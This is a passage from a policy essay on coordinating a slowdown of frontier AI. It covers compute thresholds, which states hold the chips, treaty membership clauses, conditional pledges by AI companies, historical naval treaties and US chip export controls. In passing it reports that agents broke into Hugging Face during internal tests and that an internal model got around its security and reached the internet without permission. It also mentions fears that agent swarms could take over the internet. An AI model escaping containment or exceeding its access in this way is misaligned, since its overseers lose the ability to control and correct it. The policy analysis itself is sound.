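| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second range and the third, as the theory predicted.

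AI developers are like the groups that didn't know the threshold, because nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous. Proposed bans set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Suppose the danger begins somewhere in that range, with each tenfold step equally likely to contain it. A state that doubles its largest run then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If it considers the disaster five times as bad as the doubling is good, it will go ahead, because the expected harm is only half the benefit (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). It would hold back if it knew that the danger began just above its present level. Research that narrowed the range would deter this state only if the top became at most about 32 times the bottom, rather than 1,000 times.

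The experiments may make cooperation look harder than it would be in practice. The groups had no inspectors or penalties, and Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding penalties when the threshold is uncertain. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. On the other hand, a generous student could make up for a selfish one by buying more chips, whereas no state can make up for another's dangerous training run.

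### The states able to break a limit

The number of states an agreement needs depends heavily on its compute threshold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The table shows how many H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, would reach each proposed limit within a year.

| Ban on runs above | H100s needed | Share of the world's total |
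|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.0005% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.005% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 0.05% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 0.5% |

At the MIRI draft's 2025 prices, 80 H100s would cost about $2.5 million and 80,000 about $2.5 billion. A limit of 10^24 therefore needs the cooperation of almost every country where a company or university could buy a modest cluster, while a limit of 10^27 needs far fewer states.

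The United States has most of the AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, from customs and production records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went there and about 10% went to China, including Chinese-made chips. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful models. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 were in China.

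Countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the compute, or roughly three million H100-equivalents. If thirty countries shared this equally, each would have about 100,000, enough to pass 10^27 FLOP within a year. The real distribution is surely less even, and American companies operate some of these chips. Even so, an agreement between only the United States and China would leave out several states able to break the highest proposed limit.

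Fewer countries control the supply of new chips. Production depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and advanced memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no outside country could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

China would also struggle on its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. But China already has close to two million H100-equivalents, which could together perform 10^27 FLOP in a few weeks, so an agreement would still need China to take part even if its access to new chips were controlled.

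Some states matter because of the chips that pass through them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. An agreement that excluded China would therefore need the cooperation of Malaysia's customs service, even if Malaysia used few chips itself.

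### How outsiders catch up

Even if a state outside the agreement can't buy more chips, it can still advance as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take only 10^24 FLOP in about 4.2 years.

The threefold rate has some recent support. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists this estimate alongside Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months and Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. These figures are close, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The Price of Progress* bases its estimate on the price of running models, which may not fall at the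 same rate as the compute needed to train them.

Other estimates are higher. Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, gives a best guess of 6.3-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures only how quickly later developers match an existing capability. It compares the most compute-efficient models at each level of a capability index, and its headline figure depends on subjective weights for those levels. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought 60-fold was too high but threefold was too low for developers who are catching up.

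| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 10^26 result needs only 10^24 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 4-fold | 3.3 |
| 6.3-fold | 2.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, perhaps the fairest summary, concludes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Two to four years is therefore a reasonable central range, but a much shorter time is possible.

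These rates come from thousands of researchers sharing ideas and working with ever more compute, so an isolated country might progress more slowly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that many improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. If a country limited to small runs improved by a factor of only 1.7 a year instead of 3, it would need more than eight years. MIRI similarly expects that a country with little compute would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage.

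Better data may help outsiders more. Epoch AI suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from improved training data, which are far easier to copy than a chip factory. MIRI notes that an outsider's chips will gradually fail and become obsolete, but they would have to lose two-thirds of their total computing power every year to cancel out a threefold annual gain in efficiency.

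As training becomes more efficient, an agreement will need more members. Suppose a dangerous system now requires 10^27 FLOP, which 80,000 H100s could perform in a year. If efficiency triples every year, about 1,000 H100s would be enough after four years. A coalition that at first included every state able to train such a system could therefore leave out several a few years later.

### Clauses that set a minimum membership

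States often avoid bearing the burdens of a treaty alone by agreeing that it will take effect only after enough of them have ratified it. In the ten-state example, suppose the treaty requires all ten. A state that refuses to ratify gets 0 because the treaty never begins, while ratifying gives it 6.5, so every state has a reason to join. But once the treaty is in force, a member that leaves gets 9 if the others carry on, so the treaty must also end if membership falls below the minimum.

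The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which required industrialised countries to limit greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after at least 55 states ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Several combinations of countries could have met this minimum, but the United States, with about 36% of those emissions, rejected the protocol in 2001. The other industrialised countries could then reach 55% only if Russia, with about 17%, took part. This gave Russia considerable bargaining power, and it ratified in late 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005.

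Kyoto therefore survived the loss of its most important member, but it didn't bind the United States or limit China's emissions, and world emissions continued to rise. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and the protocol remained in force without it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. At the end of 2025, nine of the required ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but members can't demand on-site inspections until it takes effect. The treaty may still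 have discouraged testing, since North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025.

A Kyoto-style rule could bring an AI agreement into force before an essential state has joined. If members needed 80% of the world's AI compute, every country except China could together meet the requirement, since they have about 90%. The United States and China could meet it by themselves, with 82%, leaving out several states capable of training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Requiring a long list of named states to ratify would close these gaps but might delay the treaty for decades, as it has the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

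Negotiators could combine the two by requiring ratification by the United States and China and by states that together control, say, 95% of AI compute and nearly all advanced chip production. They would also need to update the requirement as smaller clusters became dangerous. The test-ban list has stayed the same since 1996, but an AI list might be out of date within a few years. Members could later add states to the list and keep the agreement in force while waiting for them to join.

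## Promises to slow down only if others do

A minimum-membership clause is a conditional commitment, a promise to act only if specified others do too. AI companies have made looser promises of this kind in policy documents and essays. Such a promise may never take effect, even if it is sincere.

### What a conditional promise has to settle

Suppose a developer announces that it will stop large training runs if its rivals do. Nobody can rely on this until the developer has settled five points:

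- **Who must act.** "Rivals" could mean three American companies, or it could include every developer in China.
- **What counts as acting.** A rival might stop training, train more slowly or only delay a release.
- **Who judges.** If the developer decides for itself whether its rivals have stopped, it can always find a reason for doubt.
- **What starts the duty.** This could be a date, a signature or an inspector's report.
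- **What ends it.** Without a rule for this, one ambiguous report could end the promise, or the promise could outlast its purpose.

OpenAI's 2018 charter shows how vague such promises can be. The company promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, and to help that project instead. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but named no outsider to judge the odds or the project's values.

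President Kennedy made a much clearer promise in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The promise took effect at once. Because atmospheric tests were hard to hide, every government could judge for itself whether the condition still held. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests less than two months later.

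### How sincere promises can all fail

If developers A and B each promise to stop once the other has stopped, neither will ever stop, even if both are sincere. Both promises would be kept if both developers stopped, but they are also kept if both continue, as they are doing when they make the promises.

In September 2026, Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that AI executives and researchers increasingly thought their companies couldn't safely slow down alone, and wanted governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

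A simultaneous trigger removes the risk of being the first to commit. Each developer signs a commitment and leaves it with a neutral body. Once every developer on the list has signed, the commitments all take effect together on a fixed date. A developer that signs early can keep training until the others are bound too.

In the assurance game in the first section, A needs more than 50% confidence that B will restrain before it does so itself, but it can sign a conditional promise without any confidence in B. If B also signs, both restrain and A gets 2 instead of the −1 it would get from a race. If B doesn't sign, A gets −1 whether or not it signed. Signing is also better for A in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that inspections and penalties stop either side from cheating once the promises take effect.

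The neutral body can also combine different conditions. Suppose A and B will each stop if at least one other developer does, C needs two others and D needs three. Nobody stops if they all wait for others to go first, but if they submit their conditions, the body can tell them that stopping together would meet all four.

Now suppose D also insists that a fifth developer take part, and that developer refuses. D drops out, but the other three can still stop. If C had also needed three others, it would have dropped out too, leaving only A and B. One developer's refusal can therefore cause several willing members to drop out, and the number depends on how demanding their conditions are.

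American states have used this method since 2007 in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Members promise to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but only once members together hold 270 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. By 2024, members held 209, so none had yet had to change how it chose electors. A condition like this can make it safe to join, but it can also mean that joining may achieve nothing for decades.

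### What experiments find about matching others

Many people seem willing to cooperate if others will. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to a student who kept it. A contributed token was worth 0.4 to each member of the group, so contributing it left the student 0.6 worse off but brought the group 1.6 in total.

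Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. The experimenters then picked one member of each group at random and used that member's table to set what they paid, so everyone had a reason to answer seriously. Half of the students contributed more as others contributed more. About 30% contributed nothing whatever the others did, and 14% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them.

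On average, the conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others. This gap can destroy cooperation even in a group without free riders. If four players begin by contributing all 20 tokens, and each then gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, they will each give about 7 tokens after ten rounds. AI companies that each promised to be nearly as careful as their rivals could become steadily less careful in the same way.

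Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) ran an experiment on climate cooperation in which players with different costs and benefits negotiated contributions to a common good under several sets of rules. A uniform commitment that applied to everyone worked better than separate individual pledges, which were similar to those in the Paris climate agreement. It also worked better than a set of obligations tailored to each player, whether the rules enforced commitments or players had to sustain them on their own. Enforcement helped the uniform commitment more than it helped the other approaches.

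The payoffs in the 2001 experiment show why a uniform commitment helps. A player who raises only their own contribution by one token loses 0.6. If the lowest proposal binds everyone, the player who made it can raise all four contributions by one token by proposing one token more. That player gives up 1 and gets back 1.6, for a gain of 0.6.

Governments could choose a compute threshold in this way. Each would propose the strictest limit it was willing to accept, and the loosest proposal would bind them all. If the proposals were 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, the limit would be 10^27. No government would have to accept a stricter limit than it had proposed, but a single reluctant government could keep the limit loose for everyone. Players in the experiment also risked only money and knew what was at stake, whereas governments disagree about how dangerous a large training run is.

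### What companies promised before September 2026

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce that it is relaxing them. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

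This is a release clause, which frees a party from a promise because of what someone else has done. OpenAI decides whether the clause applies, and the trigger is a rival releasing a model, which is easier to observe than training but happens much later. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead one company after another to lower its safeguards. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a rival releases a model with safeguards of 40 and OpenAI lowers its own from 100 to 50. A third company could then cite OpenAI and drop to 60. The rule that a company must remain safer than the rival it cites limits how far safeguards can fall but doesn't stop them from falling.

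Anthropic also moved towards conditional promises. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and began to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In June, it said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did.

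That statement is weaker than a promise, since a company can expect to do something and later decide against it. Its condition was also impossible to meet at the time. Anthropic argued in June that the world lacked the tools to slow AI's acceleration deliberately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Without them, no rival could have proved to Anthropic's satisfaction that it had slowed down.

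In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, wanted Washington to back international work on the technology and rules needed to control the speed of automated AI development. As Nolan notes, they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the ability to slow down later, with a third party checking that everyone did, rather than a pause.

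The statement also left open what "pacing" would require. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined it as controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. But in November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what it meant or how it would work. Until companies agree on what counts as pacing, none of them can tell whether a rival has met the condition.

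### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made the most detailed proposal of the year in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal tests. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

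He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His three steps depend on others to different degrees:

| Step | What would happen | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company gives an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents | Nothing at Anthropic, which committed "unilaterally"; Amodei calls on governments to require it of other companies |
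| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Coordination across the industry, with government support for forms that are "legally challenging" |
| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments | Whether this is possible, given "the challenges of verifying compliance" |

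Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order. Only the first step binds Anthropic without anyone else's agreement, and it makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow anything down. The steps don't include a date, a list of companies or a number of participants that would start a slowdown.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of global agreement from Amodei's essay. Amodei considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thinks an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. But he argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit that slowed progress from extremely fast to only somewhat fast.

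If he is right, a state would need less confidence that its rival will hold back. In the earlier example, a state lost 0.4 by holding back while its rival advanced, and gained 0.5 more from joint restraint than from advancing alone, so it needed 44% confidence. Suppose a mild slowdown cuts the loss to 0.1 and the gain to 0.3. The threshold falls to 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or 25%. But if a milder agreement reduced the loss and the gain by the same proportion, the threshold would stay at 44%.

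Musk and Altman were among the leaders who agreed that day. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The day before, Altman had hinted that the companies would soon announce a joint plan. It wasn't clear whether such a pact would stop some work or only slow it, or how anyone would monitor the companies (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Altman also said that pacing would not mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

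### What companies then did

By early December, the companies had taken several steps alone but had not put a shared speed limit into effect. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its security and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The delay was a response to that incident and did not depend on what OpenAI's rivals did.

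On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a "super intelligence" accord at the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The main developers therefore joined an accord that did not slow any of them down.

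Anthropic went further at the end of November. It had started working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

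None of this waited for a rival, but it may not slow progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates what each measure would do, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up as AI accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
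| A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". The postponement is much shorter than the delay mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. All these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

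Amodei proposes a law that would forbid companies to use a much more capable new model for AI research for 60 to 90 days. Congress has not passed such a law, but it would bind every company in the country at once, so it would work as a simultaneous trigger and avoid the antitrust problem.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary with the same title, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

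Amodei also rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks Anthropic can get other companies to adopt safer practices, especially if it leads, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to copy Anthropic's safety measures. A rival deciding whether to slow down would see a competitor that had delayed one training run but still intended to lead.

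### The London naval treaties

Naval powers tested two treaty release clauses in the 1930s. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but stayed out of these limits, mainly because Italy demanded a fleet as large as France's and France refused. Britain worried that it would be held to a small fleet while its neighbours built freely.

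Article 21, known as the escalator clause, addressed this worry by letting a party exceed its own limit if it believed that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. The party had to tell the other two parties how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases in the same classes of ship. Each party judged its own security, but exceeding the limit on destroyers did not free anyone to build unlimited cruisers.

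In 1936, Britain used the clause to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap, and the United States decided to keep more of its own. One country's reaction to outsiders therefore led another to react, though only to a limited extent.

By then, Japan was leaving the system. It wanted the right to a fleet as large as Britain's or America's. In December 1934, it gave notice that it would end the 1922 Washington treaty, which limited battleships, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new conference in London. Both the Washington treaty and the 1930 limits expired at the end of that year.

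The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936. It kept the limit of 35,000 tons for each battleship and reduced the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14, but it no longer limited the size of fleets. The maximum calibre would go back to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower limit by 1 April 1937.

When Japan refused, the limit rose. The United States could still redesign its next battleships to carry 16-inch guns. Britain needed ships sooner and kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered, so it bore most of the disadvantage of waiting for Japan's answer.

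Article 25 of the new treaty contained a broader escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty built or acquired ships above the limits, a party could exceed them as far as its security required. It had to give its reasons and consult the other parties, and could act after three months.

Nobody outside Japan knew what it was building. Amid rumours of enormous battleships, the three powers wrote to Tokyo on 5 February 1938, asking for an assurance that Japan would not exceed the limits without telling them first. They warned that they would otherwise assume the rumours were true. Japan refused a week later, arguing that sharing information would not bring fair disarmament unless the size of fleets was also limited.

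The three powers invoked the clause on 31 March and raised the limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June. The United States planned ships of that size. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 for the time being, and France said it would stay at 35,000 as long as no other country in continental Europe went higher.

The three powers were right to suspect that Japan was building beyond the limits, but they had not guessed by how much. Japan had started the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, hidden behind screens. It weighed more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, so even the new limit was far too low to allow a ship that could match it.

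### When nobody can see the outsider

In 1938, the powers had to decide whether Japan's refusal to answer meant that it was secretly building oversized ships. Suppose they had initially put the chance at 50%, and that a state would refuse 90% of the time if it was building such ships and 50% of the time, out of pride, if it was not. A refusal would then raise the chance of secret building to 64%. That is real evidence, but abandoning the limits in response would still carry a 36% chance of doing so needlessly.

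Members of a treaty on training runs would have to decide what releases them from its limits when a state refuses to join. If that state's silence about its own training were enough, it could break up the agreement by saying nothing, but if members needed proof that it was exceeding the limits, it could train in secret while they held back. Members could avoid both extremes by letting silence justify a small, reversible step, such as preparing a data centre without starting a run. They could also offer the state confidential verification, so that it could show it was keeping to the limits without revealing its plans.

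Conditional promises are harder to make work for AI because a training run can be much faster than building a battleship. *Yamato* took four years to build, so its rivals had time for three months of consultation. A secret site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month, well before a consultation of that length ended.

A release clause also cannot help against cheating that nobody notices. Germany accepted the 35,000-ton limit in a 1937 agreement with Britain while it was building the *Bismarck*, which displaced more than 41,000 tons. Britain did not know the ship exceeded the limit, so it had no reason to respond.

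### Safer to join, easier to break

A release clause makes joining safer because a state can stop restraining itself if others don't show restraint. In the earlier example, which had no such clause, a state needed to be 44% confident that its rival would hold back.

Suppose a clause lets a participant respond in time to 75% of violations. Its payoff against a rival that advances rises from 0.6 to 0.9, close to the 1.0 it would get by racing from the start. The confidence it needs that its rival will hold back falls to 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1), or 17%.

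False alarms reduce this benefit. Assume that a false alarm leads both sides to resume training, so that each gets 1.0 instead of 2.5.

| Chance of a false alarm | Confidence needed to join |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 33% or more | None is enough |

Once false alarms reach 25%, the clause no longer makes joining easier. Above that, it makes joining harder.

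In a larger group, conditional promises can also cause one defection to spread. Suppose the United States has promised to hold back as long as a fourth state does, China has promised to hold back as long as the United States does, and Britain has promised to hold back as long as China does. If the fourth state trains a forbidden model, all three are released in turn, although only one of them may have felt threatened. To limit this, members could agree that only the original breach releases them, not another member's response to it. They could also agree to raise the limit by a fixed amount instead of abolishing it, say from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, as the naval powers did with tonnage.

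Members don't have to respond to every outsider. China tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere from 1964, and France resumed such tests in 1966. Neither had joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but its three original parties still kept to it. Those three already had large arsenals, so the outsiders' tests did not threaten to leave them behind. A secret training run by a state close to the frontier could matter much more.

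Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development before China agrees to do the same, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

Pausing first avoids the deadlock in which each side waits for the other to begin. The country that pauses risks losing ground, but a time limit would reduce that risk. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a two-month pause would use up perhaps a third of the American lead, and the United States would still be ahead if China did not respond. The offer works only if the United States really would resume training, since otherwise China could gain by stretching out the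 talks.

### When to lift the limits

Restraint also needs a condition for ending once it has succeeded. According to Landymore, Altman said in November that limits on superintelligence could rise as confidence in safety measures and people's own abilities grew. OpenAI would require developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

If members intend to build AI eventually, they should ask how much another month of waiting would reduce the danger, not only whether AI is still dangerous. Suppose a disaster would be as bad as losing 1,000 months of AI's benefits. Waiting reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point in the first month, and that monthly reduction halves every six months. The first month of waiting then reduces the expected loss from disaster by ten months of benefits, while giving up one month of benefits. Waiting stops being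 worthwhile after about 20 months, when another month would reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points.

The risk from non-parties means that members should lift the limits sooner. If each month of waiting also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a non-party causes the disaster, members should lift them after about 14 months. Better control of non-parties would therefore give members more time for safety research. If the risk were still large when research stopped reducing it, members would have to consider whether to build the technology at all.

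People disagree widely about how quickly safety research would reduce the risk. Amodei believes even an extra year or two could reduce it greatly. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China. In Gan's main example, an agreement can't last beyond about 19 months, which might be long enough for Amodei's purposes but not for Lifland's.

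The members would also have to agree on who decides when it is safe to resume training. If each could decide for itself, the most optimistic member would end the agreement for everyone. Suppose five members assess the evidence separately, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the danger has passed. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If lifting the limits required three of the five votes, the chance of a wrong decision would be under 1%, though only if the members did not all rely on the same faulty evidence. Requiring a unanimous vote would reduce the chance further, but any member that benefited from the limits could then keep them in place indefinitely.

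## What members can do about states that stay outside

Members of a coalition can keep their own limits and respond to an outsider's training runs by withholding chips, restricting trade, offering benefits to states that join, or threatening to stop a dangerous project by force. A threat changes an outsider's choice only if it is credible, meaning that members would still want to carry it out after the outsider ignored it.

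### Withholding chips

Denying advanced chips to a state can work even if its government does not want to stop large training runs, because it makes those runs slower and more expensive. The main evidence comes from American controls on exports of these chips to China, which began in October 2022.

China has far less computing power than the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes those and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world's compute. Individual companies can be much further behind. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the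 Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The gap in capability is much smaller. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than 14. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks.

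If only compute and efficiency mattered, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would trail by about 2.1 years if efficiency tripled each year, and by one year if it rose tenfold each year. Chinese developers have trailed by less, partly because they can learn from the leaders, for example through distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. If treaty members stopped advancing, outsiders would have no newer models to learn from. An outsider that had kept within a year of the frontier might find it much harder to pass the frontier alone.

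A steady gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without them. The clearest signs of a slowdown appeared in November 2026, but chips were only part of the reason. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu (Z.AI) missed its planned November date for a new flagship model. One unnamed source blamed this partly on better American safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Tencent has also announced a delay, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

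Scarcity also encourages developers to use chips more efficiently. In late November, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. If outsiders publish such improvements, a coalition's compute threshold becomes less effective sooner.

### Limits on remote access

Controls on shipping chips to China left Chinese companies free to rent many of the same chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted these rentals too. BIS (2026) says the aim is to make the rules on remote access consistent with those on physical shipments.

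According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and the rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

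At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need a little over five weeks to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP and about a century to reach 10^27 FLOP. The rule could therefore help enforce a limit as high as 10^27 FLOP, but it would need a much lower threshold to help enforce one as strict as 10^24.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. These countries bear some of the cost, and a coalition would want them as members. The Business Times notes that data centres in Asia are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand.

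Enforcement has been uneven. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance from May 2026 reminding exporters that they needed licences to supply Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. That requirement dated from 2023, but the government had announced in 2025 that it would not enforce some newer chip rules. Smuggling has also continued. Epoch AI estimates its extent by assuming that investigators and journalists detect only about a quarter of diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%.

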